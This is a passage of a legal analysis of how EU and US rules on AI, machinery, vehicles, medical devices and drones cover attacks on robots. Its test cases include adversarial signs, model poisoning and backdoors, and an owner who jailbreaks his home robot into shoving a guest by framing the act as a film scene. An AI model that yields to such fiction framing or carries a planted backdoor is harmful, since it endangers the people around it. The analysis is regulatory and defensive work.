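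Cybersecurity law is a poor fit for a case in which an owner persuades his home robot to hurt a guest. The Act protects commands and programs from manipulation that the user hasn't authorised, and here the user is doing the manipulating. Its definition of active exploitation requires that the owner hasn't permitted it, so the owner's jailbreak can't meet it, however badly the guest is hurt. One could still call the robot's weak refusal training a vulnerability, because the definition of a cyber threat includes harm to other people. But the owner hasn't broken into his own robot, so a prosecutor would charge him with assault.

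A backdoor in a poisoned model is easier to call a vulnerability than a tendency to misread signs, because somebody put it there for an attacker to use. Distributing the model could also be a computer crime in the US, since its parameters are information that the attacker transmits to damage a system. But there may not be a manufacturer with duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. Whoever shared the model for free may have supplied it outside any commercial activity. The packing company trained it further, but if it only uses the robot on its own bench, it hasn't put a product on the market. Unlike the Machinery Regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't treat such a company as a manufacturer.

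## When AI law requires robustness to attack

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against poisoned models and inputs designed to mislead them. The Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act cover these attacks only through general wording. However, few robots contain AI that counts as high-risk. Since July 2026, machinery has also been subject to a separate process, under which the European Commission must add similar requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

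### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" for as long as it is in use. Paragraph 4 covers robustness to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, including those that arise when people interact with it. A manufacturer can meet this duty partly with backups and fail-safe plans.

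Paragraph 5 requires a system to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It lists data poisoning, which tampers with training data; model poisoning, which tampers with pre-trained components; and adversarial examples, which are "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It also lists attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The manufacturer's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

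The words "where appropriate" qualify the choice of measures. The duty to withstand attacks comes earlier in the paragraph and doesn't contain those words, so they give a manufacturer only a weak argument for ignoring adversarial examples altogether. A packing robot in a room that only staff can enter may not need a detector for posters designed to mislead it, while a delivery robot on a public pavement probably does. Both need some protection against model poisoning, since an attacker can tamper with a model before either robot is built.

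Article 15 doesn't specify how much protection is enough. It sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed and prescribes no test. Suppose a defence stops 16 of 20 printed patches. The manufacturer could call this appropriate because no better defence exists, and an authority could reply that the robot should then have a second sensor or move more slowly. That reply is sensible for a robot that can injure people, and paragraph 4 supports it by mentioning fail-safe plans. Until a standard or a court settles the matter, the manufacturer makes the first judgement.

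The owner who persuades his home robot to shove a guest by calling it a film scene fits paragraph 5 badly, because he isn't an unauthorised third party. Paragraph 5 could arguably still apply, since its list of attacks doesn't repeat those words and the film scene is an input designed to cause a mistake. Paragraph 4, which covers resilience to errors that arise from interacting with people, is a better basis for a duty here. A robot that stops refusing violent requests when someone calls them fiction isn't very resilient to such errors.

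### Which AI counts as high-risk

A robot's AI can become high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment.

The AI Act defines "safety component" separately from the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act's definition in July 2026. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, which now means that it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property, whatever its purpose.

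New paragraphs in Article 6 exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, automation or quality control, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies. A manufacturer therefore can't take a dangerous controller out of the definition by calling it a convenience feature.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of AI that improves fuel efficiency in a household gas appliance. The AI is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning, even though saving fuel isn't a safety function. The draft counts incorrect outputs as failures, even when an external influence causes them. On this view, the delivery robot's language model malfunctions when a sign sends the robot into traffic, although the model's software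 works as built.

The Commission published this draft before the amendment took effect, so the draft quotes the old definition. Its explanation of failure should still be useful, because the amendment kept that part of the definition. But the draft isn't binding, and the Commission may change it after the consultation that closed on 23 June.

### A VLA with a separate stop

A VLA might move a robot's arm while a laser scanner and a conventional safety controller stop the arm when someone comes near. The VLA's purpose is to move objects, so it has no safety function. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), two lawyers, write that it can be unclear whether a system is an assistance function or safety-critical control, and that manufacturers should settle this early. For this robot, the answer depends on whether a failure of the VLA endangers anyone.

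The European Commission's draft supports two answers. It includes AI that controls a hazardous process and describes endangerment as "an increase in hazard". If you consider the VLA without the stop circuit, a wrong movement clearly increases the hazard. But the draft also counts a failure only if it endangers people in the context of the product, and the AI in the gas appliance qualifies only if the appliance's design lets a failure cause harm. If the circuit always stops the arm in time, a wrong movement from the VLA shouldn't hurt anyone.

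Considering the whole robot makes more sense, because that is what people encounter. It also rewards manufacturers who put the protection outside the model, though they would still have to show that the stop circuit deals with every serious danger the VLA can create. A scanner that stops the arm doesn't help if the arm has already thrown a heavy box, so the VLA would then be a safety component even with a good stop circuit.

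The third-party assessment condition will usually exclude the VLA, because the Machinery Regulation's machine-learning categories don't cover a VLA that has no safety function. The VLA can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act, because its failure is dangerous enough, even if the robot isn't listed for third-party assessment. Unless the robot belongs to another listed category, Article 6(1) doesn't make the VLA high-risk.

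A robot with both a VLA and a learned camera system for detecting people is more complicated. If the camera system keeps learning and ensures a safety function, the robot requires third-party assessment, but only for that system. This arguably means the robot as a whole meets the assessment condition, which would make a dangerous VLA high-risk too. The counterargument is that an assessment limited to the camera system shouldn't affect the VLA. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the draft guidelines treat linked AI systems as one where they jointly influence an individual decision, to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a system up. That could support the first argument if the camera system and the VLA choose movements together, although the example fits decisions about individuals more naturally than arm movements.

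### A model that stops learning before sale

Many manufacturers freeze a model after training, so its parameters stay the same until the next update. Freezing doesn't take the model outside the AI Act, because adaptiveness is optional in the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers software that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

Industry and trade unions disagree about how clear the term "self-evolving behaviour" is in the Machinery Regulation's machine-learning categories. An industry paper, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), asked the Commission to delay the assessment rules for these categories until at least 24 months after official guidance had settled the term's meaning. It warned that different interpretations could affect how engineers design a machine's safety software.

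The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replied that the list was already clear. But its reply refers in some places to machines that use AI as a safety function and in others to machines with self-evolving behaviour. A frozen camera model belongs to the first group and may not belong to the second, so the reply unintentionally supports industry's complaint about clarity. That doesn't justify delaying the assessment, because the Commission could publish an interpretation before the rules apply.

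The Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation should help, and one of the groups writing it is working on AI. The guide was still being prepared in April and won't be binding, according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

How a manufacturer sells a people-detecting camera that doesn't learn after sale can again determine whether it is high-risk. Manufacturers that sell the camera separately may be able to assess it themselves, but Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that, in the Commission's view, choosing this option doesn't remove high-risk status. The separate camera would therefore be high-risk, while the same camera built into the robot wouldn't be if "self-evolving" means learning after sale.

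The following table shows how Article 15 and both conditions apply to the test cases, assuming that no robot belongs to another category for which the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment.

| Test case | Does Article 15 describe the attack? | Is the AI a safety component? | Does the product require third-party assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth takeover | Yes, if the intruder changes what the AI does | Only if its failure endangers people, for example by making the humanoid fall | No, unless a self-evolving system ensures a safety function |
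| Printed sign | Yes, it is an adversarial example | Yes, because its failure can send the robot into traffic | No |
| Patterned vest | Yes, although the worker isn't attacking anyone | Yes, it detects people | Depends on how the camera is sold and whether it keeps learning |
| Persuaded home robot | Doubtful under paragraph 5, more likely under paragraph 4 | Probably, because its failure can injure a guest | Probably not |
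| Poisoned model | Yes, by name | Yes, unless separate protection prevents injury | No |

Article 15 describes most of these attacks well, but only the camera in the patterned-vest case has a good chance of meeting both conditions. The assessment condition excludes most of the other systems.

Radio law doesn't bring a home robot with Wi-Fi under the robustness requirement either. The Radio Equipment Directive is in Annex I, but manufacturers can always assess compliance with its ordinary safety requirement themselves. They may need a notified body for its requirements on radio spectrum, networks, privacy or fraud. Under the Omnibus, however, a product doesn't meet the assessment condition if it needs outside assessment solely for risks other than health and safety.

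An AI system can also be high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, which lists sensitive uses. If the humanoid in the shopping centre infers visitors' emotions from their faces, for example, the emotion recognition system can be high-risk under Article 6(2), whatever the Machinery Regulation requires. Article 15 would then apply to that system from 2 December 2027. Oddly, the humanoid's ability to read faces could bring stricter security duties than its ability to swing an arm.

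### What changed for machinery in July 2026

Section A of the AI Act's Annex I lists product laws that apply alongside the Act's high-risk requirements. Section B lists laws for sectors such as vehicles and aviation, where the EU adds AI requirements to the sector's own rules. The Omnibus changed the position of machinery in four steps.

1. It removed machinery from Section A and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B.
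2. It limited the parts of the AI Act that apply to high-risk AI covered by Section B. Article 6(1) still classifies the AI, but Article 15 no longer sets requirements for it directly.
3. It required the Commission to add health and safety requirements for such AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The Commission must ensure a consistent level of protection, and the delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.
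4. It gave manufacturers a way to use AI Act standards in the meantime. If a high-risk AI system in machinery meets the relevant standards cited under the AI Act, authorities must presume that it meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. This lasts until the Commission cites suitable standards under the Machinery Regulation.

The fourth step does little at first, because most of the requirements the presumption is meant to cover won't exist until the Commission adopts them. A manufacturer can follow an AI Act standard voluntarily and will probably be better prepared. But if it ignores the parts of that standard on model poisoning, an authority still has to find a breach of a requirement already in the Machinery Regulation to act against it.

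Article 6(1) still matters after the move because the new requirements will cover only AI that it classifies as high-risk. IBF Solutions notes that a connection to the Machinery Regulation no longer by itself makes AI in machinery subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The emotion-reading humanoid stays under Article 15 because Annex III classifies it as high-risk.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, a Social Europe article by ETUC writers, says the Commission "has launched a proposal" to add the requirements. No draft delegated act appears to be public as of early October 2026, so manufacturers know which AI Act articles the requirements must reflect but not how the requirements will be worded.

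### Does the move open a gap?

Article 15 of the AI Act never applied to machinery. Under the original Act it would have done so from 2 August 2027, but the Omnibus postponed that date to 2 August 2028 for all AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1). If machinery had stayed in Section A, its manufacturers would have had to comply only from that later date. These dates don't support the ETUC paper's description of the period until August 2028 as a "two-year limbo" in which machinery has lost the Act's protections.

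The postponement delays protection by a year, but it also applies to lifts and medical devices. The move to Section B doesn't add to that delay if the Commission meets its deadline.

The Machinery Regulation's own requirements, including its provisions on corruption and malicious attempts, apply from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, emphasises that they apply in full even without AI standards. The Regulation already has requirements for self-evolving machines and for logs of their safety decisions, so the ETUC paper goes too far in saying that it has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. But the Regulation has nothing as specific as the AI Act's list of attacks in Article 15 or its rules on training data quality, and a manufacturer could more easily overlook model poisoning.

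A gap could open in August 2028 if the Commission is late. Under Section A, Article 15 would have applied automatically on that date. Under Section B, the corresponding requirements don't exist until the Commission adopts them and the Parliament and Council let them pass, and the Omnibus includes no fallback.

The Commission has missed such a deadline before. It should have adopted delegated acts setting criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals in biocides by December 2013. The EU's General Court ruled in *Sweden v Commission* (2015) that the Commission had failed in its duty, but the Commission did not adopt the criteria until 2017. A member state could bring the same kind of case over machinery, but a robot maker would have no new AI requirements to follow while the court considered it.

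Some parts of the AI Act may also not carry over. Under amended Article 25(4), the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. This would help a company check a purchased VLA for tampering. Article 25 isn't among the provisions that the delegated acts must reflect. The Commission's new power covers only health and safety requirements for the machinery, so the Commission would have difficulty using it to impose duties on a separate model supplier.

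The loss would matter little to the packing company in the poisoned-model case, because Article 25(4) exempts most suppliers of free open-source components. It would matter more to a robot maker that buys a closed model and can't inspect how the supplier trained it.

A company that breaches Article 15 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Machinery Regulation instead lets member states set the penalties, and amending its technical annex doesn't change that.

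A robot already on sale might have been exempt from the new requirements even under Section A. The AI Act has a grace period for high-risk systems sold before the relevant rules apply, and according to the Omnibus, whether a type of system qualifies depends on when its first unit was sold. A manufacturer that sold one robot of a given type in July 2028 could keep selling that type without meeting Article 15, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. The delegated acts could copy this grace period or set a shorter one.

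### The case for the move and the objections

Manufacturers mainly argue that two overlapping laws would make them do the same work twice. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* lists duplicate technical documents, overlapping procedures and multiple assessments as possible results of the old arrangement. Intertek, which sells assessment services, expects the new route to reduce duplication, but not the engineering work needed to show how a robot behaves when its AI is wrong.

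The ETUC paper replies that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, which is largely true of the assessment itself. Under Section A, a manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in its sector's law and includes the AI Act's requirements in it, so it doesn't need two certificates. Industry has a better argument about the content of the requirements. The two laws define a safety component differently, and engineers would have had to reconcile two sets of requirements for the same camera. A single text written for machines could also be more precise than Article 15, for example by specifying how a robot must stop when its sensors give conflicting readings.

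Industry also wanted more time to comply with the Machinery Regulation's own security provisions. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked to align them with the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027. It argued that standards would arrive too late and that companies, especially smaller ones, would have to prepare for similar rules twice. The European Commission told its expert group in April that it foresaw no delay.

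ETUC opposed any delay partly because buyers would struggle to tell protected machines from unprotected ones. It also rejected the argument that notified bodies need harmonised standards before they can examine AI, since authorities can accredit these bodies by reviewing their procedures and staff and having them demonstrate their work on test models. This is a good reply, although assessments may vary more between notified bodies without a common standard.

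The trade unionists also worry that a narrower definition of a safety component could exclude important systems, such as AI that detects a person in front of a forklift and applies the brakes. The amended definition clearly includes that system, because its purpose is to prevent injury. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft also lists AI-based collision detection in machinery as a safety component.

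The requirements in the delegated acts might still not cover the forklift's AI, however, for a different reason. If the manufacturer builds in the braking system and freezes the system's AI model before sale, the forklift may not require third-party assessment, and the AI would then not be high-risk. Keeping machinery in Section A wouldn't have solved this, because the same two conditions applied there. The unions would gain more from a broad interpretation of "self-evolving" than from moving machinery back to Section A.

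### Can compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act replace Article 15?

Many high-risk AI systems are also products with digital elements under the Cyber Resilience Act. To avoid a double assessment, Article 12 of that Act treats such a system as compliant with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product fulfils the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, the manufacturer has the required processes for handling vulnerabilities, and the EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The Omnibus repeated this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

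Secure passwords and signed updates aren't enough, because the manufacturer's declaration must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. That level includes resistance to adversarial examples and poisoning, so a declaration that ignores them doesn't meet the condition. Under the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble, manufacturers of high-risk AI should also consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks when they assess cybersecurity risks. Article 12 therefore lets a manufacturer address these attacks under a different law, but the manufacturer must still address them.

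Article 12 also leaves Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness in place. If a camera misses people in ordinary clothes or bad light, the manufacturer can't rely on its cybersecurity declaration to show compliance with those requirements.

If a declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act can demonstrate protection against adversarial examples, the Act's idea of cybersecurity must include them, at least for high-risk AI. This has some bearing on whether a deceivable model has a vulnerability under the Act. The preamble mentions adversarial examples only for high-risk systems, so a manufacturer could object that they are irrelevant elsewhere. But the Act has one definition of a vulnerability, and it would be strange if the same weakness in the same camera counted only when the camera was high-risk.

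For machinery, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act has lost most of its practical use. It establishes compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act, which no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery, but not with any requirements the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission could write a similar rule into the delegated acts, but ETUC already argues that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't fully cover the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements on AI and protection against corruption.

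Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act remains useful for robots that are high-risk for another reason, such as a humanoid that reads emotions. It doesn't help the maker of a surgical robot, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices that have their own EU rules.

### The missing AI security standard

CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, are developing a draft standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, prEN 18282, to support Article 15. Their joint AI committee was still working on it in late 2025, and the Commission doesn't appear to have cited a finished version in the Official Journal. The European Union gave delayed standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

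This standard will probably determine much of what "where appropriate" means. It could require manufacturers to test a model with adversarial inputs, or only to document why they chose certain protections. Because a general standard must also suit software that screens job applications, it may contain little about printed patterns seen from different distances or a robot arm that must stop within a fraction of a second. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers meet the AI Act and sector laws together, and the Commission could use that request to ask for tests for such cases.

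Another European body, ETSI, has published a baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223. Manufacturers can use it now, but it doesn't give them a presumption that they comply with Article 15.

EN 50742, the machinery standard on protection against corruption, doesn't fill this role either. The European Commission's expert group expected it to be published in October 2026 and cited before the Machinery Regulation applies in January 2027. The Commission plans to add restrictions to older machinery standards where they don't cover new requirements, including those on AI safety, so a manufacturer that follows an older standard won't automatically get a presumption of conformity for its robot's AI.

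The lack of standards could lead to more outside examination in the short term. A notified body has to examine a separately sold person-detecting camera if harmonised standards don't cover its AI or its cybersecurity.

### Duties on the model underneath the robot

Robot makers often start from a model that somebody else trained. Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The Act's limited application to machinery doesn't affect these duties, because they concern the model and its provider rather than the robot.

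The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, performs many distinct tasks competently and can be part of many other systems (European Union, 2024). GPT-4o, the planner on one of the robots that Robey and colleagues attacked, easily fits this definition. A VLA is harder to classify because it can move many objects in many ways, but all its tasks may involve operating a robot arm.

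Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. The language model inside OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 2 trillion tokens. A common approximation multiplies the two numbers by six:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²².

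That is slightly below the threshold, but it excludes the image-processing parts and the later training on robot data. The threshold is only indicative, and OpenVLA's main output is movement. Larger VLAs could exceed the threshold, but their providers could argue that a model that only controls robots isn't general-purpose.

The strictest duties apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if more than 10²⁵ operations were used to train it. Providers must test these models with adversarial methods, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. These duties may give a home robot better refusal training, because its maker can build on a model that the provider has tested against jailbreaks. But systemic risks are large-scale, and the EU's code of practice for these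 models concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A provider can follow the code without testing whether a sign on a lamp post could send a delivery robot into traffic.

Providers of other general-purpose models mainly have to document them, publish a summary of the training content and follow copyright law. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. A robot maker could learn from this that a model tends to follow instructions that appear in images. But providers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the duties to document it and inform those companies, unless the model has systemic risk. The packing company that downloaded a poisoned VLA would therefore probably have no right to this information, even if the VLA counted as general-purpose.

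## Vehicles, medical devices and drones: sectors with their own security rules

A carmaker can't sell a new model in the EU until a public authority has examined its protection against attack. Most robot makers face no such examination, even if their machines use similar sensors and software. This is largely because authorities already approved the brakes and lights of cars, and everyone knew that people would drive them on roads. After the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet in 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Regulators who wanted to prevent a repeat could add security to the existing approval process. Medical devices go through a similar check. Small drones are also regulated, but their security rules are limited.

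### How a car gets its security approval

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets the security rules for cars, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles that contain at least one electronic control unit. UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, but Japan and South Korea also apply its vehicle regulations. In the EU, the rules have covered most new types of car since July 2022 and existing types since July 2024, according to the British approval authority's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (Vehicle Certification Agency).

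The authority first audits the manufacturer's "cyber security management system", meaning its processes for finding risks, testing protections, controlling suppliers and responding to attacks. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer then applies for type approval, which is permission to sell every vehicle built to a particular design, and submits its risk assessment and test results. The authority checks these documents and tests a sample vehicle for the protections they describe. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored a listed threat, left an identified risk without proportionate protection or tested too little.

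After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. It must keep monitoring until the last vehicle of that type is off the road, which could take decades. Countries that apply the Regulation accept each other's approvals, so their authorities must also share their assessment criteria to avoid depending on the most lenient among them.

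Most manufacturers organise this work around the standard ISO/SAE 21434. It covers a vehicle's electronics from concept to scrapping and prescribes no particular technology, as the scope in SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021) explains. At its centre is a threat analysis. Suppose engineers analyse a robotaxi that reads speed limits with a camera:

1. They identify what needs protection, here the correct speed limit, and what happens without it, here a car that drives too fast.
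2. They rate the damage to safety, finances, operation and privacy.
3. They trace the ways an attacker could cause it, such as altering the map data or the sign itself.
4. They rate how feasible each way is, for example from the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it takes.
5. They combine damage and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

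The method uses feasibility where machine safety uses probability. It depends on engineers thinking of possible attacks, so a team that never considers altered signs will produce an orderly analysis that omits them. A new edition could add examples, but Krzeszewski (2025), in *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition*, expected work on it to start in 2026 and take at least three years.

### Does the threat list include road signs?

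Annex 5 of Regulation 155 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Two entries mention sensors. One covers interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", and the other covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet that disrupts a sensor on the gearbox. The annex doesn't mention road signs, cameras or learned models.

The table shows the closest entries for the five test cases, if the target were a car.

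| Test case | Closest entry in the annex | Protection the annex requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth takeover | Interference with short-range wireless; gaining root access | Controls on remote access; measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access |
| Printed sign | Manipulation of what a sensor collects | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access |
| Patterned vest | Manipulation of what a sensor collects | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access |
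| Persuaded home robot | None; the list has only innocent owners whom an attacker tricks | None that fits |
| Poisoned model | Software corrupted before an update; supplies "engineered to enable an attack" | Secure updates; good development practice |

The annex covers the poisoned model better than the Machinery Regulation does, because it anticipates software that is already corrupted when a sound update process delivers it. The required protection does not help against the sign or the vest, because the attacker doesn't gain access to anything. Elsewhere, the annex suggests comparing data from different sources to detect manipulated sensor data. That would help against a deceptive sign, but the annex lists the suggestion alongside entries on falsified records such as mileage.

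However, manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk" beyond those listed, and must find another protection if the listed one is insufficient. A manufacturer could object that the Regulation defines cyber security as protection from threats to electronic components, and that a sign doesn't touch them, but I think the magnet answers this objection.

 It feeds a false physical signal to a working sensor, much as the sign does, and the annex still counts it as a threat.

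In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee found evidence of the risk in a real car. They stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and the camera in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85. The cruise control then began to accelerate the car. Mobileye, which made the camera system, replied that the altered sign could have fooled a person too.

UNECE could settle the matter by adding signs to the annex. It has revised the annex before. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records that all 35 parties present voted for a supplement with better examples of spoofed messages.

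### Control of updates

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates. It requires a manufacturer to have a second audited management system, protect updates from tampering, and check before each release whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* explains that an identification number links the approved functions to the software versions in the car. An inspector can therefore tell whether the car still runs the approved software.

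Security fixes are easier to check in ordinary software than in learned models. A programmer who corrects a Bluetooth flaw can usually show that the brakes are unaffected. Retraining a driving model to resist altered signs may change how it behaves at every junction, so the manufacturer would have to repeat much of its testing and perhaps seek a new approval, while the weakness remains. A temporary restriction that is easier to check, such as a lower speed, can provide some protection sooner.

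### What the 2026 rules on automated driving add

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Their technical content is largely the same, but the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, while the Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China may turn into national law.

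The binding text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, isn't in force yet. A notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object, and the draft fails if more than a fifth of them do. It could take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The EU already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, and their preamble on EUR-Lex calls for documentation that the system poses no unreasonable risk in relevant traffic scenarios.

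Under the draft UN rules on automated driving systems, a manufacturer must define the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather it can handle. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must then present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the rules rely more on this argument, management audits and monitoring after sale than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

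For cybersecurity, the new rules mostly build on Regulations 155 and 156. Comparing the vehicle with a careful driver may protect better against deceptive signs, because that standard applies whether or not the sign counts as a cyberattack. Mobileye's defence would carry some weight under this standard, since a careful driver can misread a well-made forgery. But a careful driver who reads "85" on a suburban street would notice the houses and not accelerate. The standard's weak point is that authorities check whether the manufacturer covered reasonably foreseeable conditions, and authorities and manufacturers may disagree about whether those include forged signs.

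Reporting may have a similar weakness. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to expand what manufacturers report from safety-relevant control units that an attacker has compromised to any cybersecurity threat to such units. A manufacturer could still decide that an altered road sign doesn't threaten the control unit. It would then report a crash as a safety event and might never report a near miss.

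In May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force. The road safety agency NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) on the global template explains that each country must start its own process to adopt the text but may decline to adopt it if it explains why in writing. The agency issues voluntary cybersecurity guidance, but its main power is to require a recall when a defect makes a car unsafe.

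### Medical devices

American law sets stricter security rules for medical devices than for cars. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Before sale, the manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities, and a list of the device's software components, including open-source ones. The manufacturer must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and provide updates, urgently when a flaw could cause uncontrolled risks. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks this material.

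The FDA's guidance on premarket cybersecurity recommends threat modelling, penetration tests and a security risk assessment separate from the ordinary safety assessment. Like the car standard, it has manufacturers judge how exploitable a weakness is. The guidance isn't binding, but ignoring it makes approval harder. A separate FDA draft from January 2025 on devices that use AI lists data poisoning and inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats to consider. For a surgical robot, poisoning is probably the more realistic of the two, because few attackers could get into an operating theatre to put a deceptive object in front of the robot.

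The EU's Medical Device Regulation is less specific. It requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to protect devices against unauthorised access as far as possible. Notified bodies examine all but the lowest-risk devices, so one would review a surgical robot before sale. The manufacturer's duty to address adversarial inputs comes from the regulation's general requirement to reduce risks rather than its security provisions. From August 2028, Article 15 of the AI Act will add an explicit duty for high-risk AI in these devices. It will apply to them because medical devices stayed in Section A of that Act's Annex I when machinery moved out.

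Whether the machinery change also covers surgical robots depends on how their parts are classified. The law firm Sidley's *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption* rules out a blanket exemption but suggests that AI for arm movement, collision avoidance or force limits may arguably count as part of the machinery, while AI for image analysis and navigation counts as part of the medical device. Manufacturers might then have to follow different procedures for different functions of one robot.

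That division is hard to defend for a robot sold as a single product. The Medical Device Regulation classifies a product by the medical purpose its manufacturer intends, and the arm that cuts tissue has the same purpose as the software that locates the tissue. The Regulation also applies machinery requirements to devices that are also machinery, where those requirements are more specific than its own. The Commission's future AI requirements for machinery could therefore add to a surgical robot's duties, but they wouldn't obviously replace Article 15. This could change because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to Section B too.

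### Drones

EU drone law regulates the product and the flight separately. Small drones for low-risk flights carry class labels from C0 to C6. A C2 drone, which weighs less than 4 kg, must have a control link protected against unauthorised access. Drones in most classes must also broadcast an identification signal. For riskier flights, the operator needs permission from the aviation authority and must have measures against unlawful interference. Most small drones have no aviation certificate, so the Cyber Resilience Act will also cover them from December 2027.

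In the US, the ordinary rules for drones under 55 pounds focus on the pilot, who must pass a test and keep the aircraft in sight. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't approve the design of most such drones and sets no general security standard for their control links. Manufacturers must make the identification function hard to tamper with, which helps the authorities trace a drone more than it protects people below. In August 2025 the agency proposed rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, including security duties for operators and manufacturers.

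Neither system tests whether what a drone senses can fool it. In 2012, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys used counterfeit GPS signals to make a small helicopter drone descend. A protected control link would not have stopped that attack, nor would it stop the landing signs that Burbano and colleagues tested. Rules that require a pilot to keep watching the drone offer some protection, because the pilot can take over when it heads for the wrong roof. That protection disappears once one person supervises many drones from far away.

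### Three machines that don't fit

A pavement delivery robot drives itself and reads signs, much like an automated van. But EU law on light vehicles excludes anything with a top speed of 6 km/h or less, so a robot limited to that speed needs no type approval and falls under machinery law. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that UN expert groups see delivery robots as a possible candidate for a future vehicle category. It also reports that France proposed a workshop in September 2026 on whether automated vehicles need a new international category, with weight and speed limits among the topics.

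Lighter rules for slow machines make sense if the danger is the robot hitting someone or something. But in the printed-sign case, the robot causes a crash by entering the road at the wrong moment, and a slow robot stays in the road longer.

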